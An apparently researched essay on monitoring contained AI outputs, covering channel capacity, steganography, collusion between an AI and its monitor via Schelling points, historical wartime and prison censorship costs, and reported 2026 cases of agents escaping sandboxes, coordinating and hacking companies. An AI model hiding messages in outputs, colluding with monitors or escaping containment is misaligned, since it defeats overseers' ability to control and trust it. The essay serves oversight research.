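# Monitoring the outputs of a contained AI: how the cost of oversight and the room for hidden messages change with the channel

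## What is being watched, and how is the size of a channel measured?

A contained AI is an AI system that is allowed to affect the outside world only through outputs its overseers can inspect. An overseer is a person, team or other program that decides whether to release an output. The output may be a single yes or no, a paragraph, a piece of software, or a long series of actions. "Boxed AI" is an older name for a contained AI, and an "oracle" is a boxed AI that only answers questions.

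A contained AI that says nothing is useless, so its overseers have to let some output through, and that output could carry more information than they asked for. Suppose a chemist asks the AI for a melting point and gets a number with four decimal places. The chemist can check the first two decimal places against a handbook, but the AI could have chosen the last two to encode a hidden message.

Eric Drexler suggested in 1986 that people might confine machines of more than human ability and study their outputs in safety, and Nick Bostrom described a question-answering oracle in 2008. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers discussed a "leakproof" AI inside a simulated world and noted that observing such a system lets information out. Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2011) recast Chalmers's problem as one of confinement, a term from Butler Lampson's 1973 note on programs that leak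 data, and proposed a protocol meant only to delay the harm while people enjoyed the benefits. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom reviewed ways to control an oracle and concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be dangerous. *The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) shifted attention from use to testing. A careful team will test a powerful system heavily before using it, but the tests may be unsafe if nothing contains the system.

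Monitoring AI outputs had become a practical matter by late 2026. In August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with software tools) had taken sustained action against real people during one of its own cyber evaluations. It paused its riskiest tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists the changes it made before resuming, which included tighter control of internet access, real-time monitoring and a review of its test design. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) recounted in *AISN #79* that agents at OpenAI and Anthropic had also reached the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into companies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, describes keeping models in sandboxes (sealed-off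 computing environments) during research and monitoring them closely once staff use them. Such monitoring depends on monitorability, which the AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines as the degree to which people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties behind it are weakening, some faster than they had anticipated.

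### Bits, entropy and capacity

The amount of information an output could carry is usually measured in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a question with two equally likely answers. Picking one of N equally likely items takes log₂ N bits, so doubling the number of items adds one bit.

Options are rarely equally likely. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, dealt with this by defining the entropy of a source X as

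H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x),

where p(x) is the probability of each possible message x. Entropy is the average uncertainty that a message removes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. An AI that answers "yes" 99% of the time has an entropy of only 0.08 bits per answer, because the listener could nearly always have guessed.

Mutual information measures how much one thing reveals about another:

I(X;Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y).

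Here H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X that remains after someone has seen Y. Let X be a random four-digit PIN, which has an entropy of 13.3 bits, and let Y be an output that reveals only whether the PIN is even. A reader of the output still has 12.3 bits of uncertainty about the PIN, so the mutual information is 1 bit, regardless of the output's length or other content.

Capacity is the highest rate at which a channel can carry information reliably, given its noise. Formally, it is the largest mutual information that any choice of input probabilities can achieve:

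C = max I(X;Y), taken over all distributions p(x).

Shannon proved that a sender can get the error rate as low as desired at any rate below the channel's capacity, C, but not at any rate above it. If an overseer flips 11% of an AI's yes-or-no answers at random, the capacity of each answer falls from 1 bit to 1 − H(0.11), or about half a bit. This halves what the channel can leak, but it also makes about one answer in nine wrong.

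The "max" in that definition matters because an AI can change how it answers. The AI that answers "yes" 99% of the time has so far conveyed at most 0.08 bits per answer, and an overseer who studies its record might conclude that the channel is hardly worth guarding. But if the AI wanted to signal, it could start answering "no" half the time, and the channel would then carry a full bit per answer. The bound on what could get out is therefore the channel's capacity, not the entropy of past answers. A sudden change like this would look odd, so a sender who wants to avoid notice cannot use the whole capacity. How much it can use is a question for the theory of hidden messages.

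### Richness and bandwidth

A "narrow" channel can have low richness or low bandwidth, and people often don't say which they mean. Channel richness is how many different outputs a single message could be, measured in bits per message. Bandwidth is how many bits the channel can carry per unit of time.

A channel with richer messages can have lower bandwidth. If one AI writes a single 3,000-bit report each week and another answers a yes-or-no question every second, the report is 3,000 times as rich as each one-bit answer, but the second AI sends 604,800 bits a week, about 200 times the bandwidth of the first.

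Limiting richness matters when the danger has to fit inside one output, such as a working piece of malicious code or a long argument, while limiting bandwidth matters when the danger is a slow leak. A 256-bit encryption key takes more than eight months to leak at one bit a day and a little over four minutes at one bit a second. In *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem*, Schroeder de Witt (2026) states the general bound that a receiver can recover at most the capacity of the covert channel multiplied by the number of messages sent through it.

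That bound holds only if the overseer has counted every option the AI has. An AI that may answer "yes", "no" or not at all has three options rather than two, so it can send up to 1.58 bits. If it can also choose when to answer, it can send more.

### A ladder of outputs

The standard starting point for estimating the size of real text outputs is an experiment that Shannon published in 1951. He had readers guess English prose one letter at a time and used the number of wrong guesses to estimate how predictable the next letter was. With a hundred letters of context, he estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, so one bit per letter is a fair round figure. An English word takes up about six characters with its space, so a 500-word answer contains roughly 3,000 bits, with a range of 1,800 to 3,900.

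The table extends this to other outputs. The middle column gives the number of bits available when an output has to look ordinary, and the right-hand column the maximum when any string of keyboard characters or any grid of pixels is allowed.

| Output and assumptions | Bits if it must look ordinary | Bits if anything can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 1 | 1 |
| One of 1,000 options | 10 | 10 |
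| Answer of 500 words (3,000 characters) | 3,000 | 20,000 |
| Program of 200 lines (8,000 characters) | 8,000 | 53,000 |
| Image of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels | 1 million | 25 million |
| One agent's tool calls in a day (one every ten seconds, 200 characters each) | 1.7 million | 11 million |

A tool call is an instruction that an agent sends to another program, such as a request to open a file or fetch a web page. The last row is a bandwidth because it covers a day of calls, which is thousands of messages.

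Some of these figures are less certain than others. The table uses Shannon's one bit per character for code and tool calls, although he tested English prose. The image figure assumes ordinary lossy compression at about one bit per pixel. A different assumption could easily change any of the last three rows by a factor of three, but that would not close the gap between the largest and smallest channels, which differ by a factor of more than a million.

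The middle column also overstates the freedom that an honest task leaves. If someone asks for the causes of the First World War, the question determines much of the answer, and a competent reader would notice if the answer wandered. The remaining freedom is mostly in the wording. Suppose that only one word in ten has one equally good synonym. A 500-word answer then leaves 50 free choices, or 50 bits. That is a small fraction of 3,000, but it is enough to identify any square metre of the Earth's surface.

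Running many agents at once multiplies the output to be monitored. About 30,000 agents run at once on Anthropic's internal platform, according to *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026), ai-monitor's German blog post about a letter that the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the British prime minister on November 29. If each agent made tool calls around the clock at the rate in the table, together they would produce about 52 billion bits a day.

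### Three dangers

Bits measure only how much information an output can carry. An overseer could look for at least three quite different things in that output.

An output can be openly harmful. For example, it might be a program that deletes files when someone runs it, or instructions for making a poison. Because the harm is in the content, a reader with enough skill and time can find it. How much skill and time this takes depends on the output. Almost anyone can check a yes-or-no answer for such harm, but checking a 200-line program takes a programmer.

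An output can also persuade its reader to do something unwise, such as trusting a bad plan or letting the AI out. Reading more carefully may not help here, because the harm comes from reading the output. The best-known evidence comes from role-play over text chat, in which one person plays a boxed AI and another plays the guard. Eliezer Yudkowsky played the AI five times, with guards who had agreed to listen for at least two hours, and Justin Corwin played it 26 times with no time limit. Both often persuaded the guard to open the box, but not always. This evidence is thin, because Yudkowsky's guards had volunteered, he never published the conversations, and the persuader was always human. It does show that we can't safely assume a guard will refuse. It also helps explain the interest in oracles limited to a few bits per answer, since such short answers leave little room for persuasion.

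An output can also hide a message for someone other than its reader. In computer security, a covert channel is a way of passing information through something not meant to carry that information. Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking one, called the cover, so that nobody notices the hidden message. Unlike with the other two dangers, an overseer can understand every word of the output, correctly judge it true and harmless, and still miss the hidden message. An expert in the subject is not much more likely to find it than a novice. It helps to know what the output would have looked like with nothing hidden in it, but overseers seldom do.

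The three require different checks, so passing one is weak evidence of passing the others. What follows is mainly about hidden messages and the cost of checking for all three.

### Who might receive a hidden message

A hidden message has no effect without a receiver, so an overseer who can rule out every receiver does not need to find the message. There are three possible receivers.

The traditional recipient of a hidden message is an outside accomplice, a person or program that sees the released outputs and knows how to read them. Who the accomplice could be depends on how widely the overseers share the outputs. If they show an answer to one analyst and then destroy it, the accomplice has to be that analyst or someone close by, but if they post it on a public website, the accomplice could be anyone.

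Another AI can also be the receiver. Hiscott and colleagues reported that OpenAI's agents had been communicating and collaborating before their July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Taylor and colleagues note that it is now common to use a language model to monitor an agent's actions. The monitor itself could then be the receiver, particularly if the two models were trained similarly.

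The last possible recipient is a later copy of the same system. Developers often restart an AI with no memory of earlier sessions, and a note in a file or a comment in a program could restore some of what it lost. Such a message doesn't have to leave the box, so the files a contained AI leaves for its later use count as outputs, and the overseer should inspect them like the rest.

Schroeder de Witt argues that if an AI and its receiver are capable agents, they may not need to meet and agree on a code first. They share a great deal of knowledge about the world, which gives them Schelling points, choices that each can expect the other to make without discussion. This shared knowledge can settle in advance which fact is worth leaking, so the channel has to carry only the value of that fact, such as whether a borrower will default or whether a patient has a particular disease. A tight limit on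 leaked bits therefore does not necessarily put a tight limit on harm. On this view, a small capacity is reassuring only if the sender is not strategic, the parties lack the shared knowledge to settle on a damaging fact, or the residual capacity (what remains after the defences have acted) is below the entropy of the most damaging fact available.

This is a worst-case argument, not an experimental result, so it doesn't show that today's agents reliably settle on such facts. But the last of the three conditions is hard to meet even in a simple case. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, whether a given patient has it carries 0.08 bits of entropy. The overseer would have to flip about one in three answers at random to reduce the capacity of a yes-or-no channel to that level.

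## What did it cost to read letters, cables and telephone calls?

Checking an output for any of these dangers starts with someone reading it. Governments have employed people to read other people's messages for more than a century, mostly in wars and prisons, and some of those readers left records of how much work it took. These records are the closest thing we have to an estimate of the work human oversight requires. They cover ordinary careful reading, because most of the writers had nothing to hide and most of the readers were looking for forbidden facts in plain sight. Finding a well-hidden message would take more work.

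### Cost per message and cost per word

*Civil Censorship* (FM 45-20, 1965), a manual by the US Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force, explained how to censor civilian communications in foreign territory that American forces occupied or controlled. To estimate how many examiners they needed, planners were to assume that each could examine 80 personal letters, 200 cables or 25 telephone calls in an eight-hour shift. That comes to 6 minutes for a letter, 2.4 for a cable and about 19 for a call. A later paragraph gives 200 to 300 cables per shift, depending on their complexity and the censor's experience, so a cable may have taken as little as 1.6 minutes. These are planning averages, and the departments did not explain how they arrived at them.

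Reading took up only part of the six minutes. The examiner first checked the envelope for diplomatic privilege, pinholes and odd markings, and noted both addresses and the postmark. The examiner then took out the letter, put a light inside the envelope to look for marks, read the letter, stamped the envelope and resealed it with tape. Other staff had already sorted the mail alphabetically by addressee, then by sender, to compare both with a watch list of people and organisations of special interest. They estimated volume by weight, at 40 letters to the pound, so an examiner cleared about two pounds in a shift.

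The manual has no figures for message length, so comparing the cost per word requires assumptions. The table is based on a letter of 250 words, a cable of 20 words, and a six-minute call at 150 words per minute.

| Channel | Messages per shift | Minutes per message | Assumed words per message | Words checked per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal letter | 80 | 6 | 250 | 42 |
| Cable | 200 | 2.4 | 20 | 8 |
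| Telephone call | 25 | 19 | 900 | 47 |

Checking a call cost eight times as much as checking a cable, but cables cost more than five times as much per word. It is less certain whether letters or calls cost more per word. If the typical call lasted three minutes, the censor would have covered only 23 words per minute, and letters would have been cheaper. That cables cost the most per word is more certain, because the average cable would have had to run to 100 words to match the letter, and senders paid by the word, so they had reason to keep cables short.

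Short messages take longer to check per word because much of the work is the same whatever their length. Someone has to log the message, compare the names with the watch list and find out who the parties are. On the table's assumptions, the rates for letters and cables fit a fixed time of about two minutes per message plus one minute for every 64 words. This is only a rough guide, because a line can be drawn through any two points, but the same line predicts 16 minutes for the 900-word call, not far from the manual's 19. If something similar holds for AI outputs, halving a 250-word answer would save only about a third of the checking time.

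### Deciding while people talk

At six minutes each, 25 calls fill only 150 of the 480 minutes in a shift. Much of the rest went to preparing for calls and writing them up. Before a call into or out of the territory, the caller had to give the operator both parties' names and addresses, the language and the topic. A business caller had to name the exact subject, such as rubber or steel. Censorship staff compared the names with the watch list, approved or refused the call, and checked the details again just before the operator connected it. A supervisor assigned the call to the best-qualified censor, and the call could go ahead only when a censor was ready to listen. Afterwards the censor wrote a summary, even if the conversation had been innocent.

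The harder problem was that the telephone censor had to decide during the call. A postal examiner could pass a letter without consulting anyone but needed a supervisor's approval for any other action, and letters that might contain a code or secret writing went to headquarters for analysis. A cable censor could consult a supervisor or ask the sender what a phrase meant. The telephone censor had nobody to check the decision, and the Departments of the Army, the Navy, and the Air Force described the censor's action as "final and irrevocable". The equipment could record a call for someone else to review, but by then the person on the other end had heard the words.

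A telephone censor had a key that cut the line and, if alert, could use it to block a word or phrase. The censor had to guess what a speaker was about to say, and weigh the damage a sentence might do against the intelligence the rest of the conversation might provide, since interrupting could reveal that someone was listening. A postal censor could often avoid this choice by photographing a letter and sending it on.

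Live traffic also makes staffing less flexible. If too many letters arrive on Monday, examiners can read some on Tuesday, but a telephone office needs enough censors for the calls people want to make now. To limit the work, the manual allowed calls only in certain languages and had censors spot-check calls within the territory. An overseer who watches an AI agent's tool calls as they take effect faces much the same constraints as the telephone censor, while one who reads a finished report before releasing it has the postal examiner's advantages.

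### Staffing the wartime censorships

The manual's rate for letters is believable, because British examiners had worked slightly faster half a century earlier. According to newspaper figures, the British postal censorship of the First World War had 4,680 staff and dealt with about 375,500 letters a day. An examiner read about 110 private letters or 86 commercial ones a day. These figures are at least consistent with one another, since reading every letter at those rates would have taken between 3,400 and 4,400 examiners, depending on the mix, leaving 300 to 1,300 people to sort, supervise and file.

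The American figures for the Second World War are harder to reconcile. McDaniel (1972), in *The War on Words*, relied on the US Office of Censorship's official report of 1945 and wrote that more than a million letters a day passed through the Office's postal stations, which had over 10,000 employees at their peak. Fiset (2001), in *Return to Sender*, also gives a peak of more than 10,000 employees, in September 1942, but writes that they opened and examined nearly a million pieces a week.

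At the manual's rate, reading a million letters a day would take 12,500 examiners. That is more than the rough size of the whole postal staff, many of whom must have had other jobs. So the daily figure can't be a count of letters read in full, and McDaniel notes that censors did not read every letter. The weekly figure is low for a staff that size. It comes to 167,000 letters a day over a six-day week, or 17 per member of staff, and only about 2,100 examiners would have been needed to read them at the manual's rate.

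The Office of Censorship's prisoner-of-war unit did work about that slowly. It handled mail to and from prisoners and interned civilians, and Fiset describes 38 people at a time processing more than fifty pieces each workday. In the six months he describes, the unit drew intelligence from 2,120 pieces of mail. It wrote one report for every 64 letters it read. If each of the 2,120 pieces produced one report, the unit read about 136,000 letters, or 23 per examiner per day. Fifty must be the number for each person, because fifty for the whole unit would come to fewer than 8,000 letters in six months. The true rate was therefore probably between 23 and a little over 50 letters a day for each examiner, well below the manual's 80.

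If ordinary censors worked at the lower of those speeds, about 7,200 of them could have opened a million letters a week. Both published figures could then be right, with a million letters a day passing through the stations and censors opening about one in six. This is a reconstruction, and prisoners' mail was unusually demanding, so the weekly figure may be an error. But the numbers are hard to reconcile with 10,000 people reading everything.

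Censors had to choose which letters to examine, and they chose mainly by looking at the outside of the envelope. McDaniel describes censors comparing addresses with a watch list, which one estimate put at 75,000 to 100,000 names. Because an enemy agent could easily use a false return address, censors also learned to recognise peculiarities of handwriting. A committee reporting on New Zealand's postal censorship in October 1944 found that examining all private letters would require a much larger staff, so censors there concentrated on air mail and the correspondence of foreigners (Papers Past, 1945).

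The American service grew fast. Fiset counts 349 people in its postal stations in December 1941 and 3,547 censors by the following March. The Office of Censorship as a whole reached 14,462 employees in February 1943. Recruits trained for little more than a week, according to McDaniel, and the agency eventually had translators for more than a hundred languages.

Even in the prisoner-of-war unit, which read mail with obvious intelligence value, an examiner reading fifty letters a day needed more than a full day to find one worth reporting. At 23 letters a day, it took nearly three days. Most of those reports would have concerned morale or conditions in the camps, not hidden messages.

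### Languages, specialists and second readers

A letter in an unusual language could be far harder to check than a long one, because often nobody available could read it. The American army's Base Censor's Office in France, which checked soldiers' outgoing mail from August 1917, reported that it had handled 49 languages with readers from the army's own ranks. It sent Japanese letters to the War Office in London and relied on YMCA secretaries in the Chinese labour camps to read Chinese ones. The office normally forwarded mail within 24 hours, but foreign-language letters sometimes took 48.

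The delay could be much longer. After Pearl Harbor, mail for Japanese internees at Fort Missoula in Montana piled up almost to the ceiling of a storage room until a censor who could read it arrived on January 21, 1942. Fiset explains that few American-born children of Japanese immigrants could read or write Japanese, and that most people who could read it well were enemy aliens, whom the government would not employ. The government turned instead to residents of Korean ancestry, who had learned the language under Japanese occupation. The shortage also affected the language internees wrote in. Iwao Matsushita, an immigrant from Seattle, wrote: "As the Japanese censor is away again I write this in English."

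The British examiners' figures imply that a commercial letter took 28% longer to examine than a private one. Business mail also needed readers who understood the subject. The American manual divided it among units for trade, finance and food, and recommended that everyone in the finance unit have experience in banking or insurance. During the Second World War, American firms could send cables in any of nine approved commercial codes, which saved money by replacing common phrases with short groups of letters. These codes added a step to censorship, because under the 1965 manual someone had to turn such messages back into ordinary language before the censor could read them.

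Checking the first reader's work also took time, and it was easy to give up under pressure. In the American army in France, a platoon or detachment commander read the men's letters and countersigned them. The Base Censor's Office then intercepted some of the sealed mail without warning and read it again, partly to see how carefully officers had done the job. It had reason to check, because officers disliked the duty and some tried to escape it by sending all their men's mail in the blue envelopes that went straight to the base censor. The office could seldom prove that they had done this.

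The base censor's staff grew from 5 people in August 1917 to 243 at the start of 1919: 33 officers, 183 enlisted men and 27 civilians. That total excludes most of the labour, which was done by officers reading letters in their own units. The army grew faster than the office did, and in late August and September 1918 the staff struggled just to move the mail through the building. Captain B. A. Adams, the base censor, thought the whole system could succeed only with thorough supervision, but his staff fell behind on rereading letters that unit officers had passed. Enough staff arrived only on November 14, three days after the armistice.

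A rule to forward mail within 24 hours makes this kind of failure hard to see. Overloaded readers meet the deadline by skipping more letters, so the backlog that would otherwise build up stays small and the people waiting for their mail notice nothing. A team that promises fast release of AI outputs could fail in the same way, so it should record how much its overseers read as well as how long they take.

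Second checks also delay innocent mail, especially when the two sets of readers follow different rules. Fiset found that the immigration service's censors at the internment camps passed more than 98% of letters with no cuts or very small ones, but the prisoner-of-war unit sometimes sent back letters those censors had already approved, weeks or months later. In August 1943 the two agencies began a two-month trial in which the unit also checked the domestic mail of a group of interned German sailors. The trial produced two intelligence reports, and mail took an average of 13 days to process, almost double what the sailors' keepers had expected. The sailors complained to the Swiss, who represented Germany's interests in the United States, and the arrangement ended as a result of the trial. Nobody had found an important letter, but the check may still have been worthwhile, since a single one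 could justify a great deal of reading.

### How much prisons read

Prisons are in some ways a better comparison for a contained AI, because the authorities know who the senders are, control every official channel and can keep monitoring for years. Even so, they read and hear much less than their own rules require.

After news reports that three convicted terrorists had written about 90 letters to extremists abroad, the US Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General examined ten federal prisons for *The Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Mail for High-Risk Inmates* (2006). The Bureau expected staff to read all the mail of inmates on its monitoring lists. None of the ten prisons did so, and staff at seven said they were reading less of it than a year earlier. The inspectors had to rely on staff accounts because the Bureau kept no count of letters received or read.

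Staff read other inmates' mail only at random. When the inspectors asked prisons to track this reading for a short period, the share of incoming letters that staff read ranged from 0.3% to 75%. Staff were more likely to read outgoing mail because officers on the midnight shift had few other duties, while day-shift mailroom staff had more letters and tight deadlines.

Telephone coverage was no better, although the phone system counted calls automatically. Some inmates, including convicted terrorists, were on an "Alert" list, which prompted staff to listen to their calls live. Eight of the ten prisons did not consistently monitor all of these calls. ADX Florence in Colorado, the highest-security federal prison, monitored fewer than half of them in the 2005 fiscal year. The regional goal for other inmates was to listen to 10 to 15% of calls, and only three prisons met it.

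Other conversations received even less attention. The rules allowed prisons to record what inmates under the strictest communication limits said to one another in the cellblock, but only ADX Florence, one of four prisons that held such inmates, did so. It could because it was built with recording equipment. The Bureau did not monitor the visiting-room conversations of other terrorist and high-risk inmates.

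The reasons resemble those of the wartime censors. Prisons had cut monitoring posts or sent the staff to cover other vacancies. At three of them, telephone monitors rotated every three months, so experienced staff repeatedly had to train newcomers who didn't know the inmates or what was unusual in their letters. Most translators were volunteers with other jobs, and nobody tested their ability. At five prisons, staff said that a foreign-language call would probably go untranslated if no colleague who spoke the language was available. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General also found that staff who did listen often lacked the training to recognise suspicious content in terrorists' conversations. A coverage figure is therefore only an upper limit on what monitoring might catch.

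Leaving most inmates' mail unread also weakens the monitoring of the few. An inmate on the list can ask another inmate to send a letter, and random reading is supposed to catch this. Its chances are easy to work out. If staff read a random share p of messages, the chance that none of n messages gets a reader is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

If staff read 0.3% of letters at random, there is a 76% chance that they read none of 90 letters in a row. If they read 10%, that chance falls to about 1 in 13,000. Random reading at 10% is therefore quite good at sampling a long correspondence, but a single letter still has a 90% chance of passing unread. A contained AI that needs to get only one message through would have that same 90% chance.

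E-mail then greatly increased the number of messages. Only 11 federal prisons offered it in 2006, but all of them did by 2009. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Prisons’ Monitoring of Inmate Communications* (2020), which mainly covers 2015 to 2017, reports that inmates sent and received hundreds of millions of e-mails in about 33 months. Staff told the auditors that the volume made it impossible to follow the Bureau's own policy.

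If "hundreds of millions" means only 200 million, the prisons handled about 200,000 e-mails a day, or roughly one per inmate. Reading them all would have taken 2,500 examiners a day at the manual's rate for letters, or 1,000 if each e-mail took no longer than a cable. Policy required full monitoring only for high-risk inmates, including about 500 whom the auditors classed as terrorists, which should have been far more manageable. Yet the auditors found that staff had only partly monitored thousands of communications involving high-risk inmates.

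Computer searches still left work to do. The auditors searched the e-mail system for selected words and found the process slow. They identified more than 7,000 e-mails that nobody had monitored, and some contained material that needed a counterterrorism expert's attention.

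## Which hidden messages got past censors, and how were others found?

To learn how many hidden messages a censor found, we need cases where we know both what the sender hid and what the censor noticed, and there are few of these. We can learn little from the number of letters the censor read. Where the sender hid the message also matters, because each hiding place calls for a different search.

Some senders hide a message in the paper itself by writing in invisible ink or attaching a microdot, a photograph shrunk to about the size of a full stop. The National Archives' *Record revealed* includes part of a July 1942 message hidden in a photograph. In it, the writer gives frank assessments of individual airmen and describes one as "silent & unapproachable". The paper can hold a long message, but the reader must receive the original object, because a typed copy of the visible text omits the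 hidden message.

Other senders hide the message in the wording. An open code is a set of innocent words that carry a second meaning agreed in advance. It usually conveys only a few facts per letter, but no lamp or chemical will reveal it. A message can also hide in the form of a letter, meaning its marks, order or layout. Finally, it can lie in whether or when something is sent. Two people might agree that any postcard means "I have arrived", and a censor could not discover this by examining the card. None of the cases below is of this last kind, but that is poor evidence that it was rare, because a censor who passed such a card had no reason to record it.

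### The doll letters

In February 1942 American censors gave the FBI a letter to someone in Buenos Aires, apparently from a woman in Portland, Oregon. The writer said she had left three "Old English dolls" at a "wonderful doll hospital" for repairs, and mentioned fish nets and balloons. According to the FBI's *Velvalee Dickinson Doll Woman*, the censors had noticed only that the contents were unusual. The Bureau's cryptographers guessed that the dolls stood for three warships in a shipyard, the nets for submarine nets and the balloons for other defences on the West Coast.

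That was still a guess based on one letter. Then four more letters to the same person came back marked "Address Unknown", and the post office delivered them to the women whose names were on the envelopes. The women said that the signatures looked like theirs and the details about their lives and dolls were correct, but that they had never sent the letters. One letter, supposedly from Springfield, Ohio, had a New York postmark.

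Accounts differ. The FBI's *The Case of the Treasonous Dolls* (2004) reports that all five letters came back, and Smithsonian Magazine's *The Spy in the Doll Shop* reports that the Springfield letter was the first to arouse suspicion. If the fuller FBI account is right, the censors picked out one of the five letters, and the other four reached Argentina.

The cryptographers could check their guess against the returned letters. One writer described a damaged Siamese temple dancer, now repaired, a few days after the aircraft carrier *Saratoga* had left Puget Sound. Another wrote that a Mr. Shaw had been ill but would be back at work soon, while the destroyer *Shaw* was under repair on the West Coast. A censor who did not follow the navy's repairs could not have seen the connection. An open code is much easier to recognise for someone who knows the secrets that might be leaked.

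The letters also led to the sender. The woman in Colorado whose name was on one of them suspected Velvalee Dickinson, a New York doll dealer whom she had been slow to pay, and other recipients of the returned letters suspected Dickinson too. The FBI matched one letter to Dickinson's typewriter and four to machines in hotels where she and her husband had stayed, and traced some of her $100 bills to Japanese officials. Agents arrested her in January 1944, almost two years after the censors had referred the first letter. She later admitted writing all five letters and confirmed that the dolls stood for types of warship.

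Odd content led the FBI to open the case, but it solved the case because of circumstances, including a wrong address on the letters that it never explained. If the address had been right, the FBI might have had only a theory about dolls and one strange letter.

### Letters from British prisoners of war

MI9, the British military intelligence branch that helped prisoners escape, ran a much larger correspondence in code. By November 1940, several prisoners in Germany were using an MI9 code to reach London (Morley, 2013, *The Camp Intelligence Officer*). MI9 taught codes to about 1% of the army and navy, most fighter pilots and 6% of other aircrew, assuming that the enemy would capture a few of them. It also wrote to the prisoners, hiding its messages in letters that seemed to be about everyday or personal matters (War History Online, *How British Intelligence Secretly Communicated With Men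 Inside POW Camps In WWII*).

John Pryor, a naval officer whom the Germans captured during the evacuation of Dunkirk, was one of the writers. German censors took his letters to his father for ordinary ones and let them through. British censors then picked out the coded requests before sending the letters on to the family. In some letters Pryor asked for maps and passports, according to the University of Plymouth's *John Pryor Letter*. Prisoners also reported on targets such as munitions dumps.

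German and British censors read the same pages, but only the British found the message. They knew that some prisoners were using a code and which signals to look for, so they need not have been more careful readers. The Germans had to judge the letters by how they read, which was a weak clue. Pryor's son told KCUR (2013) that intelligence officials warned families that some letters would "read a little strangely". A father who knew how his son normally wrote might well notice this, but a stranger reading hundreds of prisoners' letters would not.

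MI9 also tried to avoid leaving circumstantial clues. It invented aunts, girlfriends and old school friends to write to the prisoners. According to War History Online, it had outsiders write the letters so that German censors would not see the same handwriting in letters to several men. Dickinson, who had no such help, forged different signatures and used different typewriters, but the FBI's examiners could still tell that one person had typed everything.

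Pryor kept his letters but could no longer remember the whole code. His family learned what he had hidden only about 70 years later, after David McMullan, a mathematician at Plymouth, deciphered the code. Until then, even people who knew that the letters contained messages had failed to read them. Overseers of an AI could easily end up in the same position, fairly sure that an output contains something hidden but with no idea what it is.

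None of this gives a detection rate for the German censors, because London could count only the messages that arrived, not the letters the Germans had stopped. German censors could find such messages, though. Western Michigan University's *French Secret Code in POW Correspondence* shows a French prisoner's letter from the First World War that the censors intercepted and experts deciphered. The letter comes from a book the Germans published in Berlin in 1921.

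### Orders inside American prisons

Prison gangs have neither Dickinson's anonymity nor the support of an intelligence service, which MI9's writers had. Their members send messages from cells under their real names, and staff may read anything they send.

The Aryan Brotherhood, a white supremacist gang, still managed to send orders for murder. The Associated Press's *Feds target Aryan Brotherhood* (2006) describes a letter to inmates that carried a second message in invisible ink. The inmates heated the paper and found an order to "go to war" with black inmates. Within hours, prosecutors said, gang members had slipped into a nearby cellblock and killed two men. Anyone who read only the visible text would have missed the order, which became public only when prosecutors built a case around the killings.

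The ADL's *Four Aryan Brotherhood leaders convicted California* lists several methods the gang used: notes written in urine, notes in a cipher, messages passed through relatives and friends, and Morse code tapped on toilets. Blocking one of these channels would have left the others open. The leaders were in solitary confinement at the time, which is about as close as a human sender comes to being contained.

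Staff have had more success catching messages that look like code. Abadi's *Any communication in and out of jail is closely scrutinized* shows a letter, intercepted by staff at an Atlanta jail, in which an inmate had secretly ordered an attack on one of their colleagues. The FBI's *Code Breakers* describes a message of numbers and symbols that Joseph Smith, who was awaiting trial for the murder of a child in Florida, sent to his brother. The Bureau's analysts quickly broke the cipher and found references to moving the body. Smith's message was hard to read, but anybody could see that it was there. Steganography hides the existence of a message, so the invisible-ink letter needed no cipher, and its recipients only had to know to heat it.

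### What one laboratory found in seven months

These cases show how hidden messages can be detected, but not how often they are. The best count comes from a First World War laboratory, the Secret Ink Bureau of MI-8, the American army's code and cipher section. Friedman (1952), in *Secret Inks Bureau of MI-8*, gathered what official records he could find. In the first case to come to MI-8's attention, an illiterate woman had carried a letter over the Mexican border in her shoe. The hidden text was in modern Greek. Here again, the way she carried the letter was a reason to examine it.

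The laboratory opened in July 1918, after British and French experts had shared what they knew of German methods. It examined more than 2,000 letters a week until early February 1919 and found "some fifty important secret ink spy letters", which led to many arrests. The letters' subjects ranged from submarine bases to the destruction of munitions factories.

At 2,000 letters a week for 31 weeks, the laboratory tested 62,000 letters and found one important letter in about 1,240. This is a rough guide to the base rate, the share of all messages that contain something hidden, but it could be too high or too low. The true share among the letters tested was higher if the chemists missed some, and MI-8 had found before the laboratory opened that many suspicious documents "did not yield to treatment". The share in ordinary mail was lower if censors sent the laboratory mainly letters they already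 suspected, which they probably did, because 2,000 a week is a tiny part of a country's mail.

In a May 1945 memo, Pierce (1945) summarised a study of three years of enemy agents' communications that the US Office of Censorship had intercepted. Pierce wrote that recognising such letters involved many factors besides the technical problems of testing for secret writing.

### Why most flagged letters are innocent

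When the base rate of hidden messages is low, even an excellent test can flag mostly ordinary letters. Suppose that one letter in 2,000 contains a hidden message, and that a test catches 99% of those letters and wrongly flags 1% of the rest (its false-positive rate). Out of 200,000 letters, 100 contain hidden messages, and the test catches 99 of them. It also flags 1,999 of the other 199,900. Only about one in 21 of the 2,098 flagged letters contains a hidden message.

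In general, if b is the base rate, s the share of guilty letters that the test catches and f the false-positive rate, the share of flagged letters that are guilty is

s·b / (s·b + f·(1 − b)).

If the assumed base rate is replaced with the ink laboratory's one in 1,240, about one flagged letter in 14 is guilty. The laboratory could have tolerated that, since it would have had about 20 false alarms a week. It would have been much harder to tolerate at the wartime postal stations that handled a million letters a day, where the same test would have flagged 10,000 innocent letters daily. Rereading each one for six minutes would have occupied 125 examiners, and a chemical examination would have taken longer.

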